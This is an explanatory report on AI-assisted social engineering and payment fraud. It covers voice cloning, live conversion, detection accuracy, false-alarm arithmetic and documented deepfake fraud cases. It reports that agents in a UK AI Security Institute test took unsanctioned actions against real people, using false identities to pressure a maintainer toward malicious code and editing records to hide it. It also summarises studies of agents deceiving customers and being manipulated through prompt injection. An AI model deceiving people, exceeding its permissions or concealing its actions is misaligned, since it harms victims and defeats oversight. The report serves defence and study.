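# Social engineering by AI systems: fraudulent payments, false shipping instructions, and how such misuse can be anticipated

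## Social engineering and the parts an AI system can play in it

Social engineering is the practice of deceiving someone into an action that serves the deceiver, such as making a payment or giving away a password. According to IEEE's *Social Engineering (security)*, fraudsters and spies have relied on it for centuries, and it became a prominent concern in computer security as networks grew in the 1990s and 2000s. AI systems, a recent addition, can imitate another person's voice for a fraudster, hold the conversation with the victim, be deceived themselves, or deceive people without being asked to.

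Official definitions of social engineering differ in how much fraud they cover. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology lists several in its glossary entry, NIST's *social engineering*. Some cover only attempts to trick someone into revealing information, such as a password. The wider definition from the institute's digital identity guidelines includes "committing fraud by associating with the individual to gain confidence and trust". SNIA's *social engineering*, an entry in the dictionary of a data storage trade body, quotes an international standard that also covers manipulating people into performing actions. A clerk who pays a false invoice discloses no secret, so only the wider definitions fit frauds that move money or goods. In all these definitions, the victim is human. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026), a study of AI systems that operate websites on a user's behalf, extends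 the term to software, on the grounds that such systems interact with a page much as people do.

### The basic terms

A pretext is the false story that makes a fraudulent request seem reasonable, such as a caller's claim to an accounts clerk that a supplier has changed banks. *The Shadow of Fraud* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of AI and social engineering, notes that the fraudster often poses as a client or senior employee of the target organisation. In business email compromise (BEC), a fraudster poses by email or call as an executive, supplier or lawyer to redirect a company's payment. A typical example is an email in the finance director's name requesting that an invoice be paid into a new account. Despite the term, the fraudster need not have broken into any mailbox. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) put BEC losses for 2025 at $3 billion, second only to investment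 fraud at $8.6 billion. The BEC figure includes cases with and without AI.

A voice clone is synthetic speech generated from a recording of a particular person to sound like them. *Social Engineering 2.0*, a post by the marketing analyst Gaurav Belani on the blog of the computing magazine CACM, recounts an early example from 2019, in which an executive at a British energy firm sent about $243,000 to a fake supplier after a call in what seemed to be the voice of the parent company's chief executive.

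The broader term "deepfake" covers synthetic audio, images or video that show a real person saying or doing something they did not. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video meeting with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and other colleagues. The European Union's AI Act defines the term more broadly still, to include objects, places and events as well as people, provided that the content would falsely appear authentic (quoted in Zolynski, 2026, *Deepfakes and Transparency Obligations*).

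A language model is an AI system that has learned to produce text and can also hold a conversation and plan steps. A company might use one to answer customers' questions. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as email, telephone or payments, that it uses to take a series of actions towards a goal. For example, an agent might read incoming invoices, compare them with orders and pay those that match.

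### Why imitation can replace a break-in

Organisations act on an instruction because it seems to come from someone entitled to give it. A clerk makes a payment on the finance director's orders, and a warehouse releases a load to the haulier entitled to collect it, which is why some cargo thieves now pose as hauliers. Employees don't check this authority directly but rely on signs of it, such as a name in the sender field, a familiar voice, a face on a screen, or knowledge of a deal that few outsiders would have. Anyone who can produce these signs can get the payment without breaking into the company's computers.

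Security specialists recognised this long before AI could imitate people. According to IEEE, the early network years showed that even technically hardened systems were vulnerable when attackers could deceive the people with authority to use them. Ashraf (2026) observes in *Synthetic Trust Attacks*, a practitioner's model of frauds that use AI, that victims "authorize the breach themselves". In the Arup case, a genuine employee made all fifteen transfers, which totalled HK$200 million. Firewalls and password checks are designed to detect intruders, but the person instructing the bank was who she appeared to be, and the impersonation had taken place earlier, in the meeting.

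Belani says staff comply because most people do what someone who looks like their boss tells them to do, and because urgency discourages a second look. This explanation is common sense more than research. In his account of the 2019 call, the request also matched a deal the company was really working on, so accurate knowledge of the firm's business helped make the call persuasive, along with the imitated voice.

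Imitation and intrusion also make each other easier. A fraudster with access to a mailbox can see which invoices are due, and a deceptive message is a common way to get that access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists, as one criminal use of AI content, imitating a person's voice or likeness to trick system administrators into sharing login details.

### The steps of a fraud

Researchers divide social engineering fraud into stages in different ways. Yu and colleagues use four: information gathering, relationship building, exploitation and execution. Ashraf uses eight, the last of which includes hiding the proceeds and returning to the same victim. Seven stages are enough to describe frauds that end in a transfer of money or goods.

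| Link | What happens | What AI can take over |
|---|---|---|
| Research | The fraudster learns who approves payments or shipments, and who deals with whom | An agent can search public sources and sort the results |
| Pretext | The fraudster devises a reason for the request that fits the target's business | A language model can write the story in a suitable language and tone |
| First contact | An email, call or message arrives in a trusted person's name | A language model can write it, a voice clone can speak it, an agent can send it |
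| Building trust | The supposed colleague or supplier chats, gives correct details and answers doubts | A language model can hold the conversation; a voice clone can make it sound familiar |
| Instruction | The request itself follows, often with urgency and a demand for secrecy | A language model can adapt the pressure to the target's objections; a voice clone can deliver it |
| Transfer | The target sends the money or hands over the goods | Usually nothing, since the target does this; an agent may do it if the target has delegated the task to one |
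| Concealment | The fraudster moves the proceeds on and delays discovery | An agent can alter or remove traces online; receiving money or goods still takes accounts, premises or people |

The technologies in the last column can take over different parts of the fraud. A voice clone supplies only an identity, so a person or another system still has to decide what the voice will say. A language model can supply the wording, including the replies. An agent can carry out several steps, because it can look things up, send messages and act on the answers.

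Evidence that AI agents can manage the early steps of a fraud comes from outside payment fraud. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of agents in cybersecurity, reports that researching targets used to depend on experts and was hard to do on a large scale, and that agents split this work into subtasks and combine live data with stored knowledge. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company, which develops the language model Claude, disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One Russian espionage group had built automated workflows that registered internet domains, sent phishing emails (deceptive messages that lure people into giving up access) and watched for successes. The human operator stepped in mainly to refine the workflows. The group wanted secrets rather than payments, but a fraudster's preparations would look much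 the same.

*Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) shows how far researchers can automate a manipulative conversation. They gave a language model a false identity and a plan with four phases: building trust, introducing the topic, escalating pressure and exiting. The model makes casual conversation between manipulative moves and can switch from urgency to emotional pressure after a refusal. Its targets were AI agents, so the study did not measure how people would respond.

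Ashraf's main addition to earlier models is a stage called decision compression, in which the fraudster limits the victim's time and channels for checking. A demand for secrecy rules out asking a colleague, and a live video call makes it awkward to break off and phone someone. The idea is plausible and gives defenders something specific to look for. But Ashraf applies the full model to only one case, the Hong Kong transfers, and offers the links between stages as hypotheses for others to test, so the model is more useful as a description than as a finding.

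The last stage of these frauds, collecting and hiding the proceeds, has changed least. Ashraf describes concealment through layered transfers, conversion into cryptocurrency and infrastructure in several countries, but names no AI technique for it. Even with a convincing imitation, fraudsters need somewhere to receive the money, or a lorry and a place to unload stolen goods.

### Tool, operator, target and initiator

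An AI system can play four parts in this chain. The evidence for them ranges from police investigations of large losses to simulations and a single incident during a government test.

When AI is used as a tool, it disguises a human fraudster who stays in charge of the deception. The 2019 call and the Arup meeting are the standard examples, and US prosecutors have indicted three people for allegedly using AI to impersonate executives and lawyers and steal about $129 million, as CBS News' *3 allegedly used AI to steal some $129 million from companies* (2026) reports. Such frauds certainly happen, but how common they are is much less clear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that reported incidents are rising but that systematic data on their frequency and severity is limited. The FBI has begun to count them and, according to the marketing news site PPC Land, attributes $893 million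 in losses in 2025 to fraud in which AI was mentioned. People aged 60 and over account for $352 million of that, and the FBI has no 2024 figure for this group to compare. Such a total also doesn't distinguish criminals who used AI to imitate a voice from those who let it carry on the conversation.

In that second arrangement, the AI system is an operator. It runs the conversation, or a larger share of the chain, on a criminal's orders. AI is a tool when a person chooses the words and software only changes the voice, and an operator when a language model composes each reply in pursuit of a goal the criminal has set. Most of the evidence comes from experiments and from AI companies' reports on their own users. Anthropic found that in most of the cyber operations it describes, AI carried out or coordinated the work directly, while humans chose the targets and reviewed what the operation had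 stolen. These operations were mostly intrusions into computer systems, and Anthropic chose the cases because they were the most notable and says they are not typical. They show that criminals and spies will delegate whole sequences of work to AI, but they are weaker evidence of how often AI persuades someone to make a payment.

An AI system becomes the target when someone deceives it while it acts for a person or company. *When Bots Take the Bait* describes attacks through the web, where attackers can put misleading content into forms, pop-ups and confirmation prompts that an agent reads while it works. In *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios*, the attacker instead talks to the agent while posing as a relation or authority. The researchers separately test the effect of adding prompt injection, which is text that the attacker wants the agent to treat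 as an instruction. This is sensible because a false reason for a transfer and a planted command may call for different defences. Experiments like these measure how susceptible agents are, but not how often criminals try the same thing on agents that handle real money.

An AI system is the initiator when it deceives someone although nobody asked it to. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes a way to test for this in simulation. The researchers give an agent that deals with customers a business incentive to favour the outcome its company prefers, but they don't instruct it to lie. In a comparison condition, they explicitly instruct it to deny customers what they are entitled to and to give a false explanation. They also verify that the model can state the truth it later withholds, because a false answer might otherwise be due to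 ignorance.

One incident took place outside simulation, in July 2026, while the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing models on a cybersecurity exercise with access to the open internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer for approval, which the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The sequence follows the fraud chain closely, from research to concealment, except that there was no transfer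 and the agent wanted approval for code rather than money or goods.

Nobody had told the agent to deceive, but AISI had deliberately switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and in a number of runs a faulty task description led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. This explains only part of the behaviour, since agents also overstepped in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task as intended. AISI cannot yet be certain when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or say how likely such conduct is outside a test.

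## How voices, faces and live calls are faked, and how well fakes are detected

Software can fake a voice for telephone fraud in two ways. In the usual form of voice cloning, the fraudster provides text and a speech model reads it aloud in the imitated person's voice. In live voice conversion, the fraudster speaks and the software changes their voice to sound like the imitated person's as they talk.

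### Cloning a voice from a recording

Voice cloning begins with a recording of the person to be imitated. A neural network called the speaker encoder converts the recording into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes how the voice sounds. *ZONOS2 Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose embedding has 2,048 numbers. These numbers also reflect background noise, the length of the clip, the pauses and even the exact words, so the researchers pass the embedding through a statistical filter. They derive the filter from recordings whose speakers they know. It keeps what differs between people, suppresses what varies between recordings of the same person, and leaves 1,024 numbers.

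A speech model then produces the new sentences. It works much like a language model, but predicts pieces of sound instead of text. The pieces come from a codec, a program that divides speech into very short frames and represents each frame by nine codes. The speech model receives the embedding first and the text second, then predicts the codes step by step, basing each step on everything before it. The codec turns these codes back into sound. Because the embedding comes first, it can affect every frame, which keeps the voice the same throughout the sentence.

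Clark and colleagues trained their model on more than six million hours of speech, from which it learned how text maps onto speech in general. Imitating someone new therefore requires a new embedding but no further training.

The recording used to clone a voice can be short. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (2026) describes a system trained with sample clips of 1 to 60 seconds, whose embedding has only 192 numbers. *Confucius4-TTS* (2026) describes a system that reduces a recording of any length to an embedding of fixed size, needs no transcript, and can make the voice speak another language. Such systems could accept a voicemail greeting, but they won't necessarily produce a good imitation from a clip that short.

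### Changing a voice or a face live

Live conversion starts from a person's speech, so nobody has to type. According to *VOSSA* (2026), such systems typically separate the speaker's words from the sound of their voice, then rebuild the speech in another person's voice. An embedding again supplies the voice to imitate.

Live voice conversion is difficult because it must happen with little delay. Software that converts a finished recording can use the whole sentence, but a live system has only the sound that has arrived so far, plus at most a brief look-ahead. The system described in *RT-VC* (2025) has a total delay of 61.4 milliseconds: 32 for the look-ahead, 15 to collect the next piece of sound, and 14.4 to process it on a laptop-class processor. The survey *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) lists other systems with delays between 24 and 71 milliseconds,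 and describes 50 milliseconds as low enough for a conversation between people.

With live conversion, the impostor can answer questions, laugh or hesitate in real time. But a person has to speak on every call, and much of the rhythm and phrasing remains the impostor's own. Cloning from text needs no human speaker, so it suits prepared voice messages and calls in which a language model writes the replies. If a fraudster types each answer by hand, the victim has to wait.

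Face replacement in a video call also combines one person's identity with another's behaviour. For each frame, the software locates the impostor's face and estimates its position and expression. It then generates the imitated person's face with the same position and expression, blends it into the picture and passes the result to the video-call program. At 30 frames a second, the software has to produce a new picture about every 33 milliseconds and keep the lips in step with the voice. A related technique, lip-syncing, alters only the mouth in existing footage to fit new speech. Footage prepared this way can deliver a message but cannot react to a question.

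Flicker between frames and unnatural blinking, which people sometimes look for, are becoming less dependable signs of a fake. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026) point out in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* that recent generators largely remove the flicker and can imitate blinking, and that compression in video calls can erase the traces automatic detectors look for.

### How an AI agent holds a telephone call

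An AI agent that holds phone calls commonly links three programs. Speech recognition turns the other person's words into text, a language model writes a reply, and speech synthesis reads the reply aloud in a stock or cloned voice. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues note in *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) that researchers have already built automated scam callers along these lines.

Each program adds delay. People in conversation usually leave only about a fifth of a second between turns. If recognition takes 0.2 seconds, the language model 0.5 and the synthesiser 0.2, the other person hears 0.9 seconds of silence after every remark, which may sound like a bad line at first but soon seems odd. The agent also has to judge when the other person has finished. Too short a wait makes it interrupt whenever someone pauses to think, but a longer wait adds to the silence. Developers shorten the gap by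 letting the programs overlap, so that the synthesiser starts speaking a reply before the language model has finished writing it.

Interruptions are harder to handle. If an accounts clerk interrupts to ask which invoice the caller means, the agent has to stop speaking, process the question and keep track of how much of its sentence the clerk heard. An agent that keeps talking, or later refers to something it never got to say, reveals that it is a machine.

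Some newer systems replace the three programs with a single speech-to-speech model, which removes some of the delay by skipping the conversions to and from text. Such a model can also respond to tone of voice, which a transcript loses, and some can listen while they speak.

### How well people recognise synthetic voices

A fraudster who imitates a colleague must convince the listener that a particular person is speaking. Barrington, Cooper and Farid tested how well voice clones do this in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025). They cloned 220 speakers with a commercial service and asked 304 listeners whether pairs of clips came from the same person, without telling them that some voices were artificial. The typical listener answered "same person" 83% of the time for a real clip and a clone of the same speaker, 100% of the time for two real clips of one speaker,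 and 11% of the time for two different people with similar voices.

Another 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or artificial. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They did better with longer clips and with unscripted speech. The clips averaged about five seconds, so an actual call gives people more speech to judge.

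In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025), Lavan, Irvine and colleagues compared voice clones with the generic artificial voices that companies use for advertisements and audiobooks. They ran three experiments with 50 listeners each and made every clone from about four minutes of speech. The table shows how often listeners called each kind of voice human.

| Voices in the experiment | Real voices | Clones | Generic AI voices |
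|---|---|---|---|
| Real and generic | 81% | not included | 41% |
| Real and clones | 62% | 58% | not included |
| All three | 72% | 70% | 39% |

Listeners could tell generic voices from real ones reasonably well, but they could hardly tell clones from real voices. All three experiments used the same real recordings, but listeners called them human 81% of the time when they heard them alongside generic voices and 62% of the time alongside clones. Their judgement of a voice evidently depends on what else they have just heard. The researchers had removed breaths and hesitations, which a listener might use as clues on the telephone, from both the real and the artificial clips.

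The study by Bhatti and colleagues came closest to the setting of a fraud. They wrote the openings of four scam calls, about a bank account, a tax problem, a lottery and a prize. Human speakers and a commercial speech synthesiser delivered each script in a calm and an urgent version, making 16 clips of 10 to 15 seconds. The 22 American participants classified only 37.5% of the clips correctly. They most often answered "human" for six of the eight AI clips and "AI" for five of the eight human clips.

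The researchers describe this as worse than chance, but 50% isn't the right benchmark because participants could answer "unsure", which the researchers counted as wrong. The study's separate measure of sensitivity is a better guide. It compares how often people call an AI clip artificial with how often they say the same of a human one. It was near zero, which means that the participants could not tell AI and human voices apart. With 22 listeners, two synthetic voices and two human speakers, the study can't give a precise figure for the public. The artificial voices were also stock voices rather than clones, so the study tested whether people notice that a voice is artificial, not whether they mistake it for someone they know.

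Many participants said they took "um", pauses and audible breathing as signs of a human speaker. These clues did not help, because the researchers had written the same hesitations into the scripts for both the human and the AI voices. Participants who had attended security training misjudged 9.6 clips on average, compared with 10 for the whole group.

Practice seems to help only a little. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 people who played an online listening game that revealed the right answer after every clip. Accuracy was 67% in the first five rounds and 71% among people who had played more than 15 rounds. It levelled off after about 20 rounds. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses to artificial voices but did not make their answers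 more accurate.

Müller and Choong also compared their results with those of a similar game from 2021. Overall accuracy on fakes barely changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%, but accuracy on genuine speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. They conclude that people have become more suspicious of everything they hear. That is plausible, but the two games used different genuine recordings, and harder clips could explain part of the fall. Accuracy on fakes also varied between generators, and listeners recognised only 61.3% of clips from commercial services.

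None of these studies reproduces the position of a clerk who gets a call from the finance director. The clerk may have known the real voice for years and can ask questions, which should make a fake easier to notice. But the clerk isn't listening for a fake, may be under pressure, and hears the voice over a telephone line. The experiments can't show which influence is stronger, but they do show that a voice that sounds right is weak evidence of who is calling.

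### Detectors in the laboratory and outside it

Automatic detectors look for traces that speech generators leave in the sound. A detector gives each recording a score and flags it as fake if the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine speech. Researchers usually report the equal error rate, which is the share of fakes a detector misses when its threshold is set so that it wrongly flags the same share of genuine recordings. A perfect detector has a rate of zero, and guessing gives 50%.

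The best detectors of fake speech have error rates close to zero on laboratory test sets, but they often do worse on recordings from elsewhere. In *ML-ITW*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) gathered real and fake speech by 180 public figures from seven social media platforms, in 14 languages, and ran 11 published detectors on it. All 11 had equal error rates between 40% and 50%, including one that had scored 0.15% on an older laboratory set and scored 49.4% on the new collection. When the researchers trained one detector design separately on each of eight collections, the best version had an equal error rate of 27.65%. Much of the problem therefore comes from the training data, although none of the eight collections solved it.

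Earlier results were similar. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on suspicious material that internet users had flagged during 2024. Compared with older test sets, the score for how reliably detectors ranked fakes above genuine items fell by 48% for freely available audio detectors and by 50% for video detectors, which left many of them close to guessing. The best commercial audio detector classified 89% of recordings correctly. This figure may be somewhat too high, because the researchers used commercial detectors to help label some doubtful audio.

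The newest commercial detectors are much better. Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M*, tested their company's detector on ten public test sets with more than 5.6 million recordings. Its equal error rate was 0.14% on ASVspoof 5, a large laboratory set, and 11.05% on the social media collection of Li and colleagues. The social media figure is less than half the best earlier result but about 80 times the laboratory figure. At its normal threshold, the detector caught 78.8% of the social media fakes and wrongly flagged 4.3% of the genuine recordings. It gave most of the fakes it missed a very low score, so lowering the threshold would catch few of them. The share of fakes caught ranged from 97% in Spanish to 22.7% in Russian, for which the collection has only 44 fakes.

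Freely available detectors have fallen further behind. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026) reports that nine of 11 were right between 48% and 63% of the time on a test of current voice clones, and attributes this to training data from 2018 and earlier. A company that installs an old detector may therefore do little better than guessing.

To help against telephone fraud, a detector must stay accurate after a voice has passed through a phone network. *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (2026) describes a recurring loss of accuracy when detectors trained on clean audio are used on sound from phone networks or messaging apps. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that a newer kind of compression, which uses neural networks, sharply reduced the performance of otherwise robust detectors.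 But Selvarajan and colleagues' detector correctly classified at least 99.69% of recordings under each of the 12 transmission conditions in ASVspoof 5, which include telephone compression.

Compression alone no longer defeats the best systems. The social media recordings combine it with unknown generators, background music, noise and editing, and this mixture seems to cause the remaining errors. It is unclear which of the two collections a fraudulent call resembles more, since the laboratory set consists of people reading books aloud and the social media set consists of recordings of public figures. Holding a second device up to a telephone to check a call may also work poorly. When fakes in another test set were played through a loudspeaker and recorded again, the detector's success rate dropped from 99.8% to 57.6%.

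Detectors can also fail by rejecting genuine speech. In the contest that *AT-ADD* (2026) reports, leading systems rejected between 20% and 83% of the genuine recordings in one difficult collection. Most detectors also work on complete recordings, according to *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026), but the audio of a live call arrives gradually, and the warning has to come before the call ends.

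### Why rare fakes produce many false alarms

When fakes are rare enough, most of the alarms from even an accurate detector can be false. Suppose one call in 10,000 is fake, and a detector catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of real calls. In a million calls, it would catch 95 of the 100 fakes and wrongly flag 9,999 of the 999,900 real calls. Fewer than one in a hundred of its 10,094 alarms would be correct.

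In general, if *p* is the share of calls that are fake, *d* the share of fakes that the detector catches and *f* the share of real calls that it flags, then the share of alarms that are correct is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is very small, the share of alarms that are correct depends almost entirely on *f*. For half of the alarms in the example to be correct, the detector would have to flag no more than about one real call in 10,500. The same calculation works with the error rates that Selvarajan and colleagues measured, assuming that calls resemble the recordings in their tests.

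| Error rates used, for a million calls with 100 fakes | Fakes caught | Real calls flagged | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Laboratory set (ASVspoof 5) | about 100 | about 1,600 | about 6% |
| Social media recordings | about 79 | about 42,600 | about 0.2% |

At laboratory accuracy, the detector catches nearly every fake, but about 16 of every 17 alarms are false. Staff who got that many false alarms would probably start to ignore them. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (2020) warned that fewer than one video in a million might be a deepfake, in which case even an extremely accurate model would raise more false alarms than correct ones.

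Ho and colleagues reply that a company can run the detector only on calls that ask for something valuable, such as a large transfer or new bank details for a supplier, because fakes should be more common among them. Suppose the company receives 10,000 such calls and one in 100 is fake. With the same error rates as before, the detector from the example catches 95 of the 100 fakes and flags 99 of the 9,900 real calls, so almost half of its alarms are correct.

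A company can tolerate many more false alarms if an alarm leads to a short call-back before a large payment than if it cuts the caller off. This is a good argument for using detectors as an additional warning at a few high-risk points. Its weakness is that the figure of one in 100 is only an assumption. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that companies rarely know how common such attacks are, and recommend calculating the result for a range of values.

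Ho and colleagues distinguish between detecting a fake and preventing the fraud, since a warning may come after the clerk has approved the payment, or the clerk may dismiss it. They propose measuring how long before the clerk's decision a warning arrives, and comparing how many attacks fail in groups with and without a detector.

Even a perfect detector of synthetic voices would not reliably identify fraud. People who have lost the ability to speak can use a clone of their own voice, as Lavan and colleagues mention, and the detector would flag them. It would miss a human impostor who claims, in an ordinary voice, to be calling from a supplier's accounts department.

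## Payment frauds on record

According to an indictment unsealed in federal court in Manhattan on 5 November 2026, fraudsters took more than $129 million from companies by imitating chief executives with AI and posing as lawyers. Prosecutors have charged Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit with wire fraud, aggravated identity theft and money laundering. *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026) reports two arrests in Spain and one in the United Kingdom between June and September 2026, with extradition requests pending. No court has tried the case, so the details are allegations.

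### The steps of the alleged $129 million scheme

The group allegedly approached thousands of targets between July 2024 and February 2026, looking for employees with the authority to send large transfers, often in accounting departments. The first message typically came through an electronic signature service, according to Kapko's *Authorities accuse trio of using AI deepfakes to defraud $129M from businesses* (2026). In it, the supposed chief executive wrote of a "confidential financial transaction" and asked the employee to sign a non-disclosure agreement before speaking to a lawyer. Companies use such agreements in real takeovers, so the request would not have looked strange. The agreement also gave the employee a formal reason not to tell colleagues.

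The next step was a phone or video call in which the fraudsters used AI to mimic the chief executive's voice and sometimes face, according to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), a report by the Associated Press. The fake executive told the employee to contact a lawyer at a major firm who was supposedly working on the same deal. The lawyer, also an impostor, eventually told the employee where to send the money.

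Soall allegedly played most of the British lawyers, using a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call". Woollacott (2026), in *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud*, reports that the script was meant to persuade employees not to discuss the calls with their colleagues. The script is some of the most concrete evidence prosecutors have made public, and it required no AI. An employee who has never spoken to a particular lawyer can't compare the caller's voice with the real one, so a person with a suitable accent and vocabulary may be convincing enough. Prosecutors say the group used AI to imitate lawyers as well as executives, but they haven't said publicly which calls involved it.

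According to Kapko, the employees sent the money to accounts in nine countries, including Spain, Slovakia, Singapore and China. The group then allegedly converted it into cryptocurrency to hide where it came from, and shared it out. Prosecutors accuse Hazan and Sheetrit of laundering the proceeds, and quote Hazan as boasting that he had laundered more than $400 million in the previous three years. If that is true, most of the $400 million must have come from other crimes, since it is more than three times the alleged proceeds of this one. Money launderers can serve many frauds, whether or not they involve AI.

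The indictment itemises six losses, which ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs, defrauding companies* (2026) lists to the dollar.

| Company | Alleged loss |
|---|---|
| Financial technology company, United Kingdom | $11,578,474 |
| Pet food company, Florida | $5,242,747 |
| Hospital system, Missouri | $4,829,580 |
| Mutual fund company, Massachusetts | $4,639,918 |
| Hospital system, California | $2,968,497 |
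| Bank, Rhode Island | $2,684,580 |
| Total | $31,943,796 |

These six losses make up about a quarter of the alleged $129 million and average $5.3 million each. If the remaining losses were similar, about two dozen companies paid. Prosecutors may have listed the larger losses, in which case there were more victims. Either way, the great majority of the thousands of targets probably sent nothing. Such a fraud can fail almost every time and still be very profitable, because a single success brings in millions.

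### What the indictment establishes about AI

The Justice Department calls the technology "super intelligence", or "SI". The term usually refers to AI far more capable than people, which the alleged scheme would not need. Ordinary commercial services can already clone a voice well enough to mislead most listeners. Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026), a detailed summary of the release, notes that officials do not name any tools or explain how the imitation worked, so it is unclear whether the group typed text for a cloned voice to read, converted a speaker's voice live, or used different methods for different calls.

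A trial may not settle whether the group used AI either. A jury can convict someone of wire fraud for taking part in a scheme to obtain money by deception without deciding which software disguised a caller. Seized computers, recordings of calls or a participant's testimony could show how the group made the imitations. For now, the claim that it used AI rests on the word of prosecutors, who have seen evidence that the public has not. Their word is better support than a victim's impression but weaker than a tested finding.

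Sheetrit's lawyers told Kapko that he "has no connection to this matter" and that his professional advice to a range of clients on cybersecurity and technology cannot in itself make him complicit. The Associated Press got no immediate reply from Soall's lawyers and could not establish whether Hazan had a lawyer.

### Earlier losses and the evidence for AI in each

A 2019 call to a British energy firm made voice cloning known as a method of fraud. The firm's chief executive thought he was talking to his boss at the German parent company, and recognised the accent and manner of speaking. The caller asked him to send €220,000 (about $243,000) to a Hungarian supplier within an hour, and he did. The fraudsters called back to say that the parent company had reimbursed the money, then called again to ask for a second payment. By then the executive had noticed that no reimbursement had arrived and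 that the call came from an Austrian number, so he refused. The first payment had already moved from the Hungarian account to Mexico and other places. The firm's insurer, Euler Hermes, covered the loss.

Euler Hermes is also the source of the claim that the fraudsters used AI. Its fraud expert believed they had imitated the voice with commercial software, but nobody has published a technical analysis of the call, and investigators identified no suspect. A talented human mimic would also fit the known facts. Later accounts often leave out this uncertainty. For example, IT Pro's *FBI embarks on cyber criminal detainment spree*, published later the same year, presents the use of AI as fact.

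A much larger loss followed in January 2020. A branch manager in Hong Kong took a call from someone who sounded like a director of the parent company. The caller said the company was about to make an acquisition and that a lawyer was coordinating it. Emails that seemed to come from the director and the lawyer supported the story, and the manager authorised transfers of $35 million. The United Arab Emirates investigated because the case affected parties there, and its investigators suspected at least 17 people. They asked the United States for help tracing about $400,000 of the money, which had reached American accounts.

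The evidence for AI in this case comes from those investigators. In their request to the US authorities, which became public in 2021, they wrote that the fraudsters had used "deep voice" technology to simulate the director's speech. An official investigation carries more weight than an insurer's opinion, but the investigators did not explain in the request how they reached that conclusion. The request also shows that the emails helped deceive the manager. A manager who had received only the call might have asked for written confirmation, which in this case was already in the inbox.

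The use of AI is better established in the 2024 fraud against Arup, because both the Hong Kong police and the company confirmed that the fraudsters used fake voices and images. The employee first received a message, supposedly from the chief financial officer in Britain, about a secret transaction. She suspected phishing until she joined a video meeting and recognised the people she saw. She then sent the HK$200 million to five bank accounts in Hong Kong, and discovered the fraud only when she later checked with head office. Law Journal Newsletters' *Deep Fake of CFO on Videocall Used to Defraud Company of 25M* (2024) treats a case like this as part of the longer history of email fraud, in which criminals often study an executive's mailbox to learn about current projects and find out when the executive will be unavailable for a call.

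Police believed that the fraudsters had prepared the video for the Arup meeting in advance from publicly available recordings, and that the participants gave the employee instructions without really conversing with her. If so, the fraud worked without live face replacement, though people often take it as proof that fraudsters can replace several faces in a live conversation. It required a meeting in which a junior participant would expect to listen and would not interrupt a senior executive with questions.

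In March 2025, the finance director of a multinational company in Singapore received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as the company's chief financial officer, asking for a video conference about a restructuring of the business. A supposed lawyer asked the director to sign a non-disclosure agreement. On the video call, the director saw people who appeared to be the company's senior executives, and afterwards transferred about $499,000. When the fraudsters asked for a further $1.4 million the next day, the director became suspicious, and the company's bank alerted the police. Officers in Singapore and Hong Kong, where most of the money had gone, froze it within days. The police attributed the faces on the call to deepfake technology, but again there are no technical details.

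The Singapore case followed almost the same script as the alleged $129 million scheme, with a senior executive, a confidential deal, a non-disclosure agreement, a lawyer and a call. This does not prove that the same people were responsible, because fraudsters copy methods that work and were using fake lawyers to defraud companies well before voice cloning.

The 2026 case of Fideuram, the private banking arm of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, involved nearly €100 million. That is close to the $129 million alleged in the Manhattan indictment, which covers many companies and about 20 months. But the size of a loss does not show how much AI contributed to it. In April 2026, a jury in Ohio convicted three people over a fraud that cost more than 1,000 victims about $215 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *25 Defendants Convicted in International $215M Scam That Targeted 1,000+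 Victims* (2026). Prosecutors describe an email hacking scheme that reached 47 states and 19 countries. The total is about two thirds higher than in the Manhattan case, but the average victim lost about $215,000, compared with millions for each company listed in the Manhattan indictment.

### Attempts that failed

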